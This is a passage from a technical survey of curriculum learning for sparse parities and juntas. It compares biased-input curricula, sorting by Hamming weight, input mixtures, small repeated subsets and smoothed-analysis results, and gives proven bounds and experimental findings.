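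The suitable output weights alternate in sign and are as large as 2k. Small errors in the hidden neurons can therefore combine into an output error as much as 2k² times as large, or 800 times for k = 20, so the proof needs a large first batch. In Section 2, about 50,000 examples were enough to tell relevant from irrelevant coordinates, but here the weights also have to be nearly equal.

The biased phase identifies the relevant coordinates and also gives them equal weights. Equal weights are important because they make each neuron depend on the relevant bits only through s. A network that ignored the irrelevant coordinates but had Gaussian weights on the relevant ones would have to learn the parity of all its remaining inputs. Shoshani and Shamir's theorem shows that noisy gradient descent can't learn this parity once k is large enough.

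### The two theorems and their cost

With the ordinary hinge loss, the first step moves the irrelevant weights too. Their gradients are μ² times those of the relevant weights, so scaling the relevant weights to 1 makes the others μ². Cornacchia and Mossel choose the bias so that μ² = 1 − 1/(2(d − k)). The weighted sum of the inputs then encodes both how many of all d coordinates equal −1, which determines its main part, and how many of the irrelevant ones do, which determines a small correction.

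These two counts determine the label, because the parity over the support is the parity over all coordinates times the parity over the irrelevant ones. But the network needs a separate neuron for each pair of counts, or about d² kinds of neurons instead of k + 1. Since the constants are random, it also needs spare neurons so that every kind occurs. For d = 100 and k = 20, the proofs use about 98,000 neurons with the hinge loss and 127 with the covariance loss to get a 95% chance that every kind occurs.

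The theorems guarantee an error of at most ε on uniform inputs, with high probability, under these conditions:

| | hinge loss | covariance loss |
|---|---|---|
| size of support | k ≤ d/2, with d and k even | k ≤ d, with k even |
| hidden neurons | d² | k |
| batch size | d¹⁰/ε² | d²k³/ε² |
| steps | d⁶/ε² | k⁴/ε² |
| total operations | d¹⁹ | d³k⁸ |
| total for d = 100, k = 20 | 10³⁸ | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ |

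All entries omit constants and logarithmic factors, and the totals also omit the dependence on ε. Each total is the product of d, the number of neurons, the batch size and the number of steps, because each neuron takes about d operations to process one input.

The hinge-loss guarantee is too weak to be useful at practical sizes. For d = 100 and k = 20, the bound of d¹⁹ is 10³⁸ operations, and trying all 5.4 × 10²⁰ candidate supports would be far quicker. Even for k = d/2, where exhaustive search is slowest, the number of candidates exceeds d¹⁹ only from about d = 140. The covariance-loss bound is below the number of candidates at d = 100, but it is still loose, since the explicit formula in the proof gives 6.5 billion steps with ε = 0.1 and 127 neurons.

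The theorems matter because k doesn't appear in the exponent, whereas it does in the lower bound for noisy gradient descent on uniform inputs. That lower bound relies on gradients having only polynomial precision, and Cornacchia and Mossel note that their proofs still work under this restriction. So the curriculum's success doesn't depend on more precise gradients than the lower bound allows.

The training in these proofs is far from ordinary in several ways. The layers train separately, and all input weights start at zero. The designer has to know k to set the constants and the learning rate, which is about 2,800 for k = 20, μ = 0.95 and 127 neurons. The hinge-loss proof also requires an extreme bias. For d = 100 and k = 20, p is 0.9984, so about 85% of the biased inputs contain no −1.

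Abbe and colleagues removed the need for a huge learning rate. Their version of phase one takes d steps of bounded size, up to logarithmic factors. The relevant weights drift steadily towards a fixed positive value, while random fluctuations keep the irrelevant ones close to zero. The result covers supports of constant size and still relies on layerwise training and the covariance loss. They also prove a version for the hinge loss, but only with large batches and a single large first step.

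The main practical obstacle is obtaining the data. Cornacchia and Mossel assume an oracle that labels inputs drawn with any chosen bias, and they call this an important limitation because most applications have a fixed dataset. When d = 100, a large uniform dataset can't replace the oracle, because only about one uniform input in 25,000 has 30 or fewer coordinates equal to −1, and fewer than one in 10²⁴ has three or fewer. The method therefore requires either a way to request labels or a dataset that already contains inputs with few coordinates equal to −1.

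### Experiments with ordinary networks

Cornacchia and Mossel also tested the curriculum without the special losses and initial weights used in their proofs, training fully connected ReLU networks with SGD on the squared loss. In the main experiment, a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons learned 20-parities over 100 coordinates with a batch size of 1,024. They trained it on biased inputs until convergence, then on uniform inputs.

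Starting from p = 39/40, the network learned the parity in 16,000 epochs. Its error on uniform inputs stayed at ½ throughout the biased phase, then dropped quickly to zero after the switch. The plateau resembles the hidden progress that Barak and colleagues found on uniform inputs, but here the experimenter sets its length by choosing when to switch. The biased phase makes the later drop possible, but someone who watched only the error on uniform inputs would see no reason to continue it.

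Without a curriculum, the same network showed no meaningful correlation with the target after 25,000 epochs. This doesn't rule out success in a longer run, but the SQ bound makes it very unlikely for a problem of this size.

The experiments also included a gradual schedule, in which p changes linearly from its starting value to ½ during training. With this schedule, the error on uniform inputs fell slowly to zero without a long plateau, probably because inputs with larger values of s appear gradually, so the network can extend the function it has learned from small counts to larger ones. Cornacchia and Mossel proved nothing about this schedule for parities and left the comparison with a fixed number of phases to future work.

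To see how training time grows, they varied d from 25 to 100 and k from 5 to 10, using either p = 1/16 with 2^k hidden neurons or p = 1 − 1/(2k) with d hidden neurons. A bias towards −1 works as well as a bias towards +1, because flipping every coordinate changes a parity by at most its sign. They counted the steps needed to bring the training error below 0.01 in each phase and averaged the total over 10 runs. For every k, this total grew roughly as a power of d. These experiments cover only small supports and a fourfold range of d, so they can't establish the exponent for large problems.

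The experiment with different starting biases (section 2) supports the division into two tasks. Nearly all of the variation in training time came from the biased phase, and the length of the uniform phase changed only modestly. This is expected if the bias determines how quickly the network finds the support but has little effect on how long it then takes to fit the function.

### Increasing the number of flipped bits

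A curriculum can also select its easy examples from a fixed dataset, without an oracle. In *Generalization on the Unseen*, Abbe and colleagues sort the training inputs by Hamming weight, which they define as the number of coordinates equal to −1. Their Degree-Curriculum starts with the inputs whose Hamming weight is at most a small limit r. Each time the training loss falls below a threshold, it raises the limit and continues training on the larger set, until the set includes all the data.

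This could help because each increase in the limit adds a term to the simplest function that fits the parity and leaves the earlier terms unchanged. With a limit of r = 1, that function is 1 − 2s. Raising the limit to 2 adds 4·C(s, 2), and raising it to 3 adds −8·C(s, 3), which gives the f₃ of the table above. If the limit keeps rising, a network that favours low degrees can therefore learn the parity one term at a time, much as it would learn a staircase, even though the same preference misleads it when it trains only on sparse inputs.

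Abbe and colleagues tested the method on the parity of all the bits, for 16-bit and 30-bit inputs. They trained a network with four hidden layers on uniformly drawn inputs. They tuned the learning rate for training without the curriculum, and used the same data, batch size and learning rate with and without it. For 16 bits, the limit rose in four stages (4, 8, 12 and 16), and the curriculum reduced the number of examples needed. For 30 bits, the limit rose by one at a time. The network learned this parity with the curriculum but failed without it, even with 100,000 examples.

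In both tasks every coordinate is relevant, so there is no support to find. The experiments therefore show that a curriculum can help a network fit the function, which is the part of the problem that Cornacchia and Mossel leave to the uniform phase. The experiments don't show that sorting a uniform dataset helps a network find a small hidden support among many irrelevant coordinates. Abbe and colleagues also don't prove that the algorithm works.

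The method needs enough sparse inputs in the dataset. With 16 coordinates, about 4% of uniform inputs have a Hamming weight of 4 or less, which is plenty for the first stage. With 30 coordinates, 100,000 uniform inputs include about 16 on average with a Hamming weight of 5 or less, and usually none with 3 or less. The first few stages of the 30-bit curriculum therefore have almost no data, and most of the learning must happen later, when the limit is higher. The shortage gets worse as d grows. Abbe and colleagues expect that requesting labels for sparse inputs directly would be more efficient, but this again requires the kind of oracle Cornacchia and Mossel assume.

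## Whether the order of the examples matters or only their mixture

If a dataset already contains some sparse inputs, the learner needs no oracle. It can train on the sparse inputs first or train on everything in random order. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe and colleagues prove that training on the sparse inputs first can reduce the number of training steps on the same data. Medvedev and colleagues hold that success depends on the overall mix of examples in the training data, not their order. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern datasets with very different shares of sparse inputs.

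### A proof that order saves steps

Abbe and colleagues draw every input from a mixture. With probability ρ the input is sparse (here, biased with a fixed positive mean μ), and otherwise it is uniform. Standard training draws each batch at random from the whole dataset. Curriculum training uses only sparse inputs at first and then the whole dataset.

To find the sparse inputs, the learner counts the coordinates equal to −1. Sparse inputs have (1 − μ)d/2 of them on average and uniform inputs have d/2, so the threshold is halfway between these averages, at (½ − μ/4)d. For d = 100 and μ = 0.98, the averages are 1 and 50 and the threshold is 25.5. About one uniform input in 3.5 million falls below it. The learner can do this sorting without labels or knowledge of the support. Abbe and colleagues sorted ten million inputs with 100 coordinates in less than a second on average.

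When the sparse inputs come first, a two-layer network trained with bounded step sizes learns any k-parity of constant size in about d steps, ignoring logarithmic factors (see Section 3). The number of steps doesn't depend on ρ, which affects only how much data the learner has to sort. The theorem requires ρ to be at most about 1/√d, so the mixture on which it guarantees accuracy consists almost entirely of uniform inputs.

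Without a curriculum, the accuracy of noisy gradient descent after T steps is at most

½ + (TPA/τ) × √(1/C(d, k) + C_k ρ²μ^(4k) + 1/B).

This bound adapts Abbe and Sandon's bound from Section 1 to parities and small batches. It holds for fully connected networks of any depth, with any loss and any learning rates, if the initialization is symmetric across coordinates. P is the number of weights, A is the threshold for clipping gradients, and τ is the size of the added noise. The factor TPA/τ limits how much a training run can amplify a weak signal from the labels.

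The terms under the root measure that signal. The term 1/C(d, k) is the probability that two random supports coincide, and 1/B is the sampling error of a batch of B examples. The remaining term comes from the sparse inputs. When k is constant and d is large, two random supports rarely overlap, so the product of their parities contains 2k different coordinates. This product averages μ^(2k) on sparse inputs and zero on uniform ones, so it averages ρμ^(2k) on the mixture. Squaring this average gives ρ²μ^(4k). The constant C_k depends on k.

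Abbe and colleagues conclude that standard training barely beats guessing after about d steps if k is at least 6, ρ is at most d^(−3−δ) for some δ > 0, and B is at least 1/ρ². They assume about d weights, a constant A and noise of about 1/d, so TPA/τ is about d³. Multiplying the square roots of the sparse-input and batch terms by d³ gives values of order d^(−δ), which vanish as d grows.

The condition on k is slightly too weak, however, because the formula supports the conclusion only for k of at least 7. For k = 6, C(d, k) is about d⁶/720, so the square root of its inverse is about 27/d³. Multiplying by d³ leaves 27, which gives an upper limit of 27.5 on an accuracy that can't exceed 1 anyway. For k = 7 the same calculation gives 71/√d, which tends to zero as d grows but falls below ½ only when d exceeds about 20,000. For k = 8 it gives about 200/d, and a little over 400 coordinates are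 enough. Replacing the theorem's uniform noise with Gaussian noise would change P to √P and cover k = 6 as well, but Abbe and colleagues note that this would complicate their proof for the curriculum.

For constant k, the curriculum's proven advantage is polynomial. If the fraction ρ of sparse inputs is d^(−4) and k is at least 8, standard training needs about d² steps, while the curriculum needs about d. Even if sparse inputs are much rarer, the bound rules out success only within about d^(k/2−2) steps.

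The theorem also bounds the number of training steps, not the number of examples. To collect d batches of sparse inputs, the learner has to sort about dB/ρ examples. Standard training could use the same dataset for d/ρ steps without repeating an example. For ρ = d^(−4), that is d⁵ steps, far more than the d² steps that the lower bound rules out. So the theorem doesn't show that a learner with a curriculum learns more from the same amount of data. Abbe and colleagues say they have no lower bound on the number of examples for standard training.

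The bound also requires enormous batches, with B at least 10¹⁶ for d = 100 and ρ = d^(−4). Smaller batches weaken the bound through its 1/B term. No known proof technique gives a comparable bound for SGD without added noise, though Abbe and colleagues don't expect such noiseless training to do better on ordinary networks.

### Experiments with five relevant bits

In their experiments, Abbe and colleagues use shares of sparse inputs between 0.0001 and 0.5, far larger than those in the theorem. The target is the product of five of the 100 coordinates, and μ is 0.98. They trained all layers of a network with four hidden layers together, using SGD on the squared loss with batches of 64. The curriculum runs trained only on the sparse inputs until the training loss fell below 0.01, then on the whole training set.

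With training sets of 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples, both methods needed fewer examples as ρ increased. The curriculum's advantage was largest at ρ = 0.01 and smaller at lower and higher values. At the smallest values of ρ, standard training needed a million examples, which is also enough when all inputs are uniform, so a few sparse inputs scattered among the uniform ones made no visible difference.

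In a related test with parities of several sizes, the curriculum succeeded on all of them with 100,000 examples. At ρ = 0.01, about 1,000 of these are sparse, and each coordinate equals −1 in about ten of the sparse inputs. For a 5-parity, the label is −1 in 96% of those cases if the coordinate is relevant but in only 5% if it is irrelevant, a difference that is easy to detect. At ρ = 0.0001, the same dataset would contain about ten sparse inputs, most likely all with the label +1, so there would be nothing to learn from them.

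To count training steps separately from examples, Abbe and colleagues also ran both methods with fresh examples at every step. The curriculum needed about the same number of steps for every ρ, as the theorem predicts. Standard training, in random order, needed more steps as ρ decreased, but at ρ = 0.5 it needed fewer than the curriculum.

They don't explain the harm, but a likely reason is that half of every batch is already sparse, so the network can easily find the support without a separate phase. Training only on sparse inputs delays learning about typical values of s, the number of relevant coordinates equal to −1. It may also lead the network to fit a function like f₃ in Section 3, which it then has to unlearn.

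The advantage at small ρ also appeared in other networks. A two-layer network with 65,536 neurons showed the same pattern on 7-parities with the squared, hinge and covariance losses. A transformer gained less, but the gain was still clear, especially at shares such as 0.001. The advantage disappeared when μ was only 0.02, because the "sparse" inputs were almost uniform. The curriculum was also less reliable for targets that are sums of several products.

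### One mixture in random order

Medvedev and colleagues distinguish the *training distribution*, which supplies the examples, from the *target distribution*, on which they evaluate the learned function. They call a difference between the two a *positive distribution shift* (PDS) if it makes learning easier. In this framework the learner trains on one distribution throughout, whereas Cornacchia and Mossel's two-phase curriculum changes the distribution during training.

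Their theorem for parities with noisy labels uses the algorithm described in Section 2, with half biased and half uniform inputs. If each label is wrong with probability η, the algorithm has an error of at most η + ε on noisy labels after about

d² log(2d/ε)/(1 − 2η)²

examples, and the running time is d times as large, because each example updates d averages. For d = 100 and k = 20, the calculation in Section 2 gives about 360,000 examples without label noise and 570,000 with η = 0.1.

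The theorem shows that random order is good enough, but it doesn't show why the mixture should contain uniform inputs. This algorithm is finished once it has found the support, and using only biased inputs would reduce the number of examples from 360,000 to about 91,000.

A network also has to learn the function, so the composition of the other half matters too. Medvedev and colleagues prove a theorem for a two-layer network with 4d + 6 neurons. The first layer takes a single gradient step with a penalty that sets small gradient entries to zero. The designer, who has to know k, chooses the penalty to remove only the entries of irrelevant coordinates. SGD then trains the output layer. For a fixed error and noise level, the theorem requires about d⁹ examples and steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is 10¹⁸ for d = 100, so the guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest.

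Here each input from the second half of the training distribution is generated by choosing the number of coordinates equal to −1 uniformly from 0 to d, then placing them at random. This makes every possible value of s equally likely. For k = 20, each value from 0 to 20 appears in about 4.8% of these inputs, whereas uniform inputs have s = 0 about once in a million. The network can therefore learn the right label for every value of s, and the guarantee extends to any target distribution, including one with mostly sparse inputs.

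In this second half, picking the number of −1s uniformly is the same as drawing p uniformly between 0 and 1 for each input and then drawing the coordinates independently with that p. The second half therefore contains every bias that a gradual curriculum from p = 1 to p = ½ would pass through, but in random order. The proof removes the stages from the data but not from the training procedure, since the learner still trains its layers one after the other.

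Medvedev and colleagues trained both layers of a standard network together on the 25-parity over 50 coordinates from Section 3, for which biased inputs alone were not enough. They also tried purely uniform inputs and an equal mixture of uniform inputs and inputs with μ = 0.96, which is almost exactly the best bias for k = 25. After a million steps, only the network trained on the mixture predicted the labels of uniform inputs well. This held whether 0%, 2% or 5% of the training labels were wrong.

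The network saw 64 million examples, while there are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ possible supports. An ordinary network can thus learn a parity without any curriculum, even when there are far too many possible supports to search exhaustively. The experiment doesn't test whether ordering the examples would help further, because none of its three training distributions changes over time.

*Learning through Internalization* (2026) applies the same framework to examples with hints of different lengths, which it also combines in one fixed mixture.

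### How the share of sparse inputs decides the matter

The calculation from Section 2 also applies to a dataset in which a share ρ of the inputs is sparse and the rest are uniform. The sparse inputs give a gap of g = μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1) between relevant and irrelevant coordinates, and the uniform inputs give none, so the gap over the whole dataset is ρg.

If a fraction ρ of the examples are sparse, averaging over the unsorted dataset shrinks the signal by a factor of ρ but doesn't shrink the random error. Each product is +1 or −1 whether the input is sparse or uniform, so the average of m products still has an error of up to about 1/√m. Suppose m₀ sparse examples are enough to find the support. A learner that averages over the unsorted dataset then needs m₀/ρ² examples. A learner that sorts first needs m₀/ρ examples, since about m₀ of them are sparse. Sorting therefore reduces the data needed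 by a factor of 1/ρ.

For d = 100, k = 20 and μ = 0.95, m₀ is about 49,000. The last column of the table is for a learner that sorts the data but then ignores order, filling half of each batch with sparse inputs and half with uniform ones.

| share of sparse inputs ρ | unsorted, random order | sparse inputs first | half of each batch sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 196,000 | 98,000 | 196,000 |
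| 0.1 | 4.9 million | 490,000 | 980,000 |
| 0.01 | 490 million | 4.9 million | 9.8 million |
| 0.001 | 49 billion | 49 million | 98 million |

Medvedev and colleagues choose their training distribution, so they can set ρ, the share of sparse inputs, to ½. Ordering the examples then reduces the data needed by at most a factor of two, so random order is a reasonable choice. Abbe and colleagues start from a dataset in which sparse inputs may be rare. If only one input in 1,000 is sparse, an unsorted batch hides the signal almost completely, and training on the sparse inputs first uses 1,000 times less data.

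The last column suggests that most of this saving comes from separating out the sparse inputs, not from the order of the examples. A learner that can recognise sparse inputs can also increase their share in every batch, and it then needs only twice as much data as the curriculum, for any ρ. On this point the calculation supports Medvedev and colleagues, since a curriculum works mainly by temporarily changing the distribution of the training data.

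The step counts of Abbe and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their curriculum took about the same number of steps at every ρ they tried, and random-order training on an even mixture (ρ = 0.5) took fewer steps than the curriculum did at any ρ. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each run ended when the loss on its own mixture was low enough, and an even mixture contains more easy inputs. A better test, which neither paper reports, would start from a dataset with 1% sparse inputs, train with either the curriculum or balanced batches from that dataset, and judge both on uniform inputs.

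The calculation also accounts for the peak at ρ = 0.01 in the 5-parity experiment, if we also assume that a small parity can be learned from uniform inputs alone. The network needed about a million uniform examples to do this, so standard training should never need many more. The estimates below assume that roughly 1,000 sparse inputs are enough to find the support.

| ρ | standard training | curriculum |
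|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 0.0001 | 1 million | 1 million |

The absolute saving is largest at ρ = 0.01, because both methods get enough sparse inputs when these are common and neither does when they are very rare. These figures are rough because they omit the examples a network needs to fit the function after finding the support. For k = 20, learning from uniform inputs is impractical, so in practice the advantage of sorting keeps growing as ρ falls.

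The factor of 1/ρ² depends on the learner giving every example the same weight. A neuron that is active only when nearly all coordinates are +1 would be inactive on most uniform inputs, so those inputs would add no noise to its gradient. About m₀/ρ examples would then be enough without sorting. Neurons with random starting weights don't have this property, since a dense input is about as likely to activate them as a sparse one. The neurons in the theorem of Medvedev and colleagues don't have it either, because their input weights start at zero. But a designer who expects rare sparse inputs could build neurons with this property into the network.

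The calculation also covers only the search for the support. Order might still help a network fit the function, as the rising limit on the number of −1s seemed to do in the 30-bit experiment of Section 3. But that curriculum also gave sparse inputs a larger share of the early batches, so it doesn't separate order from mixture any better.

### Starting on a small repeated subset

A schedule can speed up training even when no example is easier than the others. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers on noiseless parities with uniform inputs, where half of the d coordinates were relevant. With a limit of 10,000 steps and batches of 256, more data often made the result worse. For d = 16, test accuracy was perfect with a training set of 8,000 examples, 74% with 80,000 examples, and 50% with fresh examples at every step.

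Paren then tried three schedules on a dataset of 80,000 examples. The transformer trained on a fixed tenth of the data for the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the steps, and on all of it afterwards. The 90% schedule did best. It made about 288 passes through the 8,000-example subset and only about three through the full dataset.

The benefit is faster training. The next table gives training and test accuracy for d = 18, first with 10,000 steps for every dataset, then with steps proportional to the dataset's size, so that each example appears about 320 times.

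| training examples | 10,000 steps: training / test | 320 passes: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% / 54% | 82% / 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% / 76% | 87% / 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% / 55% | 79% / 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% / 50% | 100% / 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the training set without learning the parity. With 80,000 examples, it couldn't fit even the training set in 10,000 steps, but it learned the parity perfectly in 100,000 steps. (Both columns use 10,000 steps for 8,000 examples, so the five-point difference in that row indicates how much results vary between runs.) Paren says the results don't mean that more data lowers the accuracy a model can eventually reach.

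Paren also reports that larger datasets are still slower to fit when the number of passes is equal. At d = 22, training accuracy was 90% with 24,000 examples and 77% with 240,000, even though the larger dataset was trained for ten times as many steps. But test accuracy was 60% with the smaller dataset and 70% with the larger one. Some of the gap in training accuracy probably reflects memorisation, which is easier with fewer examples, so the gap is weak evidence that the parity itself takes longer to learn with more data.

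Ordinary multilayer networks behaved differently in these experiments and generally improved with more data. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, however, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) did find the effect in such networks. They trained a two-layer network on 6-parities over 20 coordinates. It converged in 1,500 steps with 16,384 random examples, but needed more than 2,000 steps with all 1,048,576 possible inputs, and each of those steps took 64 times as much computation. They computed every gradient from the entire training set, so differences between batches can't explain the gap.

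Liu and colleagues found that the speedup from repeating a small random sample does not depend on the slight biases its coordinates have by chance, which could reveal the support in the way described in Section 2. They chose small training sets in which every coordinate averaged exactly zero, both overall and separately for each label, and the speedup remained. They also trained on fresh inputs with the same biases as a small sample, but this helped much less than repeating the sample itself, unless the biases came from fewer than 32 examples.

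The proposed explanation concerns the relative size of the weights in the two layers. The gradient for the input weights is proportional to the output weights, which start out small, so the input weights hardly move at first. The output weights grow when a neuron's activity correlates with the label. Over all possible inputs this correlation is tiny, but in a sample of N examples it is typically of order 1/√N by chance. On a small repeated set, the output weights therefore grow quickly in a consistent direction, which speeds up learning in the input layer when training moves on to the full data.

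Liu and colleagues prove this for 2-parities and a simplified network with quadratic neurons. Ignoring logarithmic factors, training first on N examples, with N between d and d², and then on the whole distribution takes about (Nd)^(1/4) steps. Training on the whole distribution from the start takes about √m steps, where m is the width of the network. For d = 100, N = 1,000 and m = 100,000, the formulas give about 18 steps and 316 steps.

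If this explanation is right, the labels in the first phase shouldn't have to be correct. Liu and colleagues replaced them with random ones, and later training on true labels was still much faster than without the first phase. The random labels contained no information about the support, so the first phase can't have revealed it. The advantage of the small dataset disappeared when they made the initial input weights smaller and the initial weights of the later layers larger. Separate learning rates for the two layers also greatly reduced it. A small first dataset therefore has roughly the same effect as better initial weights and learning rates, but needs less tuning.

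For transformers, making the initial attention weights larger or giving them a higher learning rate also narrowed the gap on parities. Paren changed the overall learning rate and saw the same trend, but didn't adjust the layers separately, so better settings might reduce the benefit of the schedule. Paren doesn't identify a mechanism and suggests measuring the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients.

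These schedules speed up training on problems that are already small. With 8 relevant coordinates out of 16, there are only 12,870 possible supports, which a computer can check almost instantly. Sparse inputs remove the steep growth in computation with k, but the experiments give no reason to think that repetition does. The small set also doesn't have to come first. Liu and colleagues compare their schedule with a method that Charton and Kempe proposed in 2024, in which every batch throughout training combines examples from a small repeated set with fresh ones.

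## Random changes to the input distribution

In the methods described so far, a designer picks the bias or selects the sparse inputs, but inputs can also be biased by chance. A product distribution, in which the coordinates are independent, has d means, which are all exactly zero when the inputs are uniform. Randomly chosen means would almost never all be zero, so uniform inputs might be a hard exception rather than the typical case.

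### Smoothed analysis

Computer scientists study questions of this kind with *smoothed analysis*. Spielman and Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is usually fast, although it takes exponential time on some specially constructed problems. In smoothed analysis, an adversary picks the worst possible problem, small random changes are made to its numbers, and the algorithm has to succeed with high probability over those changes.

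*Decision trees are PAC-learnable from most product distributions* (Kalai and Teng, 2008) applied this to learning. The adversary picks a target function and d means, and each mean then shifts by an independent random amount between −c and c. The learner receives labelled examples from the perturbed distribution and must predict labels on that same distribution. Since the adversary picks the target before the perturbation, it can't adapt the target to the final means. Kalai and Teng compare this to an adversary with a "trembling hand".

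Kalai and Teng's algorithm learns decision trees. A decision tree reads one coordinate at a time, and each value determines which coordinate it reads next, until it reaches a leaf with a label. A k-parity can be written as a decision tree with 2^k leaves. For uniform inputs, the best algorithms Kalai and Teng knew of take time of order d^(log d) to learn trees with about d leaves. Under perturbed means, their own algorithm takes time polynomial in d and the number of leaves, for any fixed c above zero.

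The algorithm builds products of centred coordinates, starting from the empty product. It tries adding one more coordinate to each product it has kept, and keeps the longer product if it correlates strongly enough with the label. It then predicts the sign of a weighted sum of all the products it kept. With a parity and uniform inputs, the search would stop at the first step, because no product shorter than the parity correlates with the label. Kalai and Teng prove that random means almost always prevent this by ensuring that whenever a product has a large weight in the target, every product of a subset of its coordinates has a fairly large weight too. Random means therefore turn the target into a staircase, as a common bias does for a parity. Kalai and Teng call the shorter products "breadcrumb features", because they lead the algorithm to the longer ones.

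The proof treats the weight of a shorter product as a polynomial in the random shifts, where no shift is raised to a power above one. Such a polynomial is rarely close to zero. If it has degree m and a leading coefficient of at least 1, and the shifts are uniform between −1 and 1, its absolute value is at most ε with probability at most 2^m·√ε. For m = 4 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this bound is 1.6%.

*Learning and smoothed analysis* (Kalai, Samorodnitsky and Teng, 2009) extends the result to DNF formulas, which are ORs of ANDs, and to finding the best approximating tree when no tree fits the labels exactly. Earlier algorithms for both problems needed membership queries, in which the learner requests labels for inputs of its own choice. Boosting, the obvious method, trains a series of weak predictors, each on the errors of the previous ones. It is difficult to use here because the first predictor depends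 on the random means, so its errors form a new target that is not independent of the perturbation. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by proving that the large weights alone determine a good approximation, so the learner never needs a second target. They write that the distributions on which their algorithms fail are "few and far between" for any given target.

These algorithms were designed for the proofs, whereas ID3 is a popular heuristic that grows a decision tree greedily. In *ID3 Learns Juntas for Smoothed Product Distributions* (2019), Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach prove that under perturbed means, ID3 learns any *junta* that depends on at most about log d of the d coordinates in polynomial time. They also conjectured that greedy methods would learn every decision tree of small depth in this setting. *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (2021) refutes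 this, so an algorithm that learns juntas under a random perturbation may still fail on other shallow trees.

### A random shift of Gaussian inputs

Cornacchia and colleagues prove results of the same type for gradient descent on neural networks, which none of the work above covers. They start with Gaussian inputs. In a *single-index model*, the input x has d independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the label is y = f(w·x) plus noise, where f is a function of one real variable. The vector w has length 1 and is hidden from the learner, like the support of a parity.

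Hermite polynomials have the role here that parities have for bits. The first few are t, t² − 1 and t³ − 3t. They are uncorrelated under Gaussian inputs, and any reasonable f is a constant plus a weighted sum of them. The *information exponent* I of f is the lowest degree, starting from 1, that has a nonzero weight. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026) gives these examples:

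| f(t) | information exponent |
|---|---|
| t, or ReLU(t) | 1 |
| \|t\|, or t² | 2 |
| t²·exp(−t²) | 4 |
| k-th Hermite polynomial | k |

The exponent I determines how slowly gradient descent starts. A random initial direction has an overlap of about 1/√d with w, and the pull towards w is proportional to the overlap raised to the power I − 1. This initial pull has size about d^(−(I−1)/2), so detecting it takes about d^(I−1) examples, which is a million for d = 100 and I = 4. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved this rate in 2021 for a version of SGD that keeps the weight vector at length 1. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that standard SGD also needs roughly d^(I−1) steps when I is at least 2.

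Now suppose that the inputs have a random mean α, whose coordinates are themselves standard Gaussian. The projection w·x becomes t + μ, where t is standard Gaussian and μ = w·α is the shift along the hidden direction. For f(t) = t², the label is

(t + μ)² = t² + 2μt + μ².

The shift has created the linear term 2μt, and the information exponent falls from 2 to 1. In general, the weight of the linear term is the average slope of f around μ,

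F₁(μ) = average of f′(t + μ).

For f(t) = t²·exp(−t²), this equals −2μ³·exp(−μ²/3)/(27√3), which is zero only at μ = 0. The correlation between the label and t has magnitude 0.23 at μ = 1, but only 0.0003 at μ = 0.1. For small μ, F₁ always shrinks like μ^(I−1), so functions with a high information exponent need a substantial shift.

Cornacchia and colleagues prove that F₁(μ) is rarely close to zero for any f that is nonlinear and has bounded slope, with constants that depend on how steep and how curved f is. They bound the probability that |F₁(μ)| is at most λ by exp(−c·log(1/λ)^(3/2)). The exponent 3/2 should be 2/3, as the last step of their proof gives. For f(t) = |t|, this probability shrinks only in proportion to λ, too slowly for the printed bound to hold. The corrected bound still tends to zero as λ does, so their conclusion stands.

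If f is known, about d·log²d examples are enough to find w. The training procedure resembles a two-phase curriculum, first using shifted inputs to find a direction that clearly overlaps with w and then switching to unshifted ones. The guarantee holds with probability just under ½ because half of all random starting directions point away from w, but a few restarts would fix this. If f is unknown, a network with one hidden layer needs about d² examples to find w and about d³ to also approximate f.

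Transforming the labels before training can also reduce the exponent. The lowest value any transformation can achieve is called the *generative exponent*, and SGD can benefit from it by reusing examples. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), the generative exponent also determines the statistical query lower bounds for single-index models. A random shift reduces the information exponent to 1, and therefore also the generative exponent, which is never larger.

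The perturbation moves every coordinate by about one standard deviation, although Cornacchia and colleagues call it small. Their proof also covers smaller shifts, with worse constants.

### Juntas with random means

For Boolean inputs, Cornacchia and colleagues draw each coordinate's mean μ_i independently and uniformly between −s and s, with s at most ¾. The target is a k-junta with a fixed k, which they allow to take any real values. Under uniform inputs, such a function is a weighted sum of parities. If c_S is the weight of the parity over S, the covariance between the label and x_j is

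(1 − μ_j²) × Σ c_S ∏ μ_i,

where the sum runs over all sets S that contain j, and each product over the other members of S. For a parity there is only one such set, so the covariance is (1 − μ_j²) times the product of the other relevant means. With one common mean, this is the formula from Section 2.

Giving every coordinate the same bias is enough for parities but not for all juntas. For the target x₁(x₂ − x₃)/2, the covariance between the label and x₁ is (1 − μ₁²)(μ₂ − μ₃)/2, which is zero whenever μ₂ and μ₃ are equal. If the means are drawn independently at random, this exact cancellation almost never happens. Cornacchia and colleagues prove that, except with a small probability, the covariance for each relevant coordinate is at least s^(k−1), up to constants that depend on the target.

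They then prove that a two-layer ReLU network learns any k-junta with a batch of about d² examples. The training procedure follows Cornacchia and Mossel's proof with the covariance loss (Section 3). With a batch of B examples, sampling error in the first layer's single step gives each irrelevant weight a value of order 1/√B. These errors add up to at most about d/√B, which is small once B is well above d².

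After the step, all neurons have the same input weights and differ only in their thresholds, so the network can compute only functions of one weighted sum of the inputs. This is enough for a parity, which depends only on how many of the relevant coordinates equal −1, but a general junta also depends on which ones do. Choosing the coordinates' means at random gives the relevant coordinates different weights, so different settings of these coordinates almost always have different sums.

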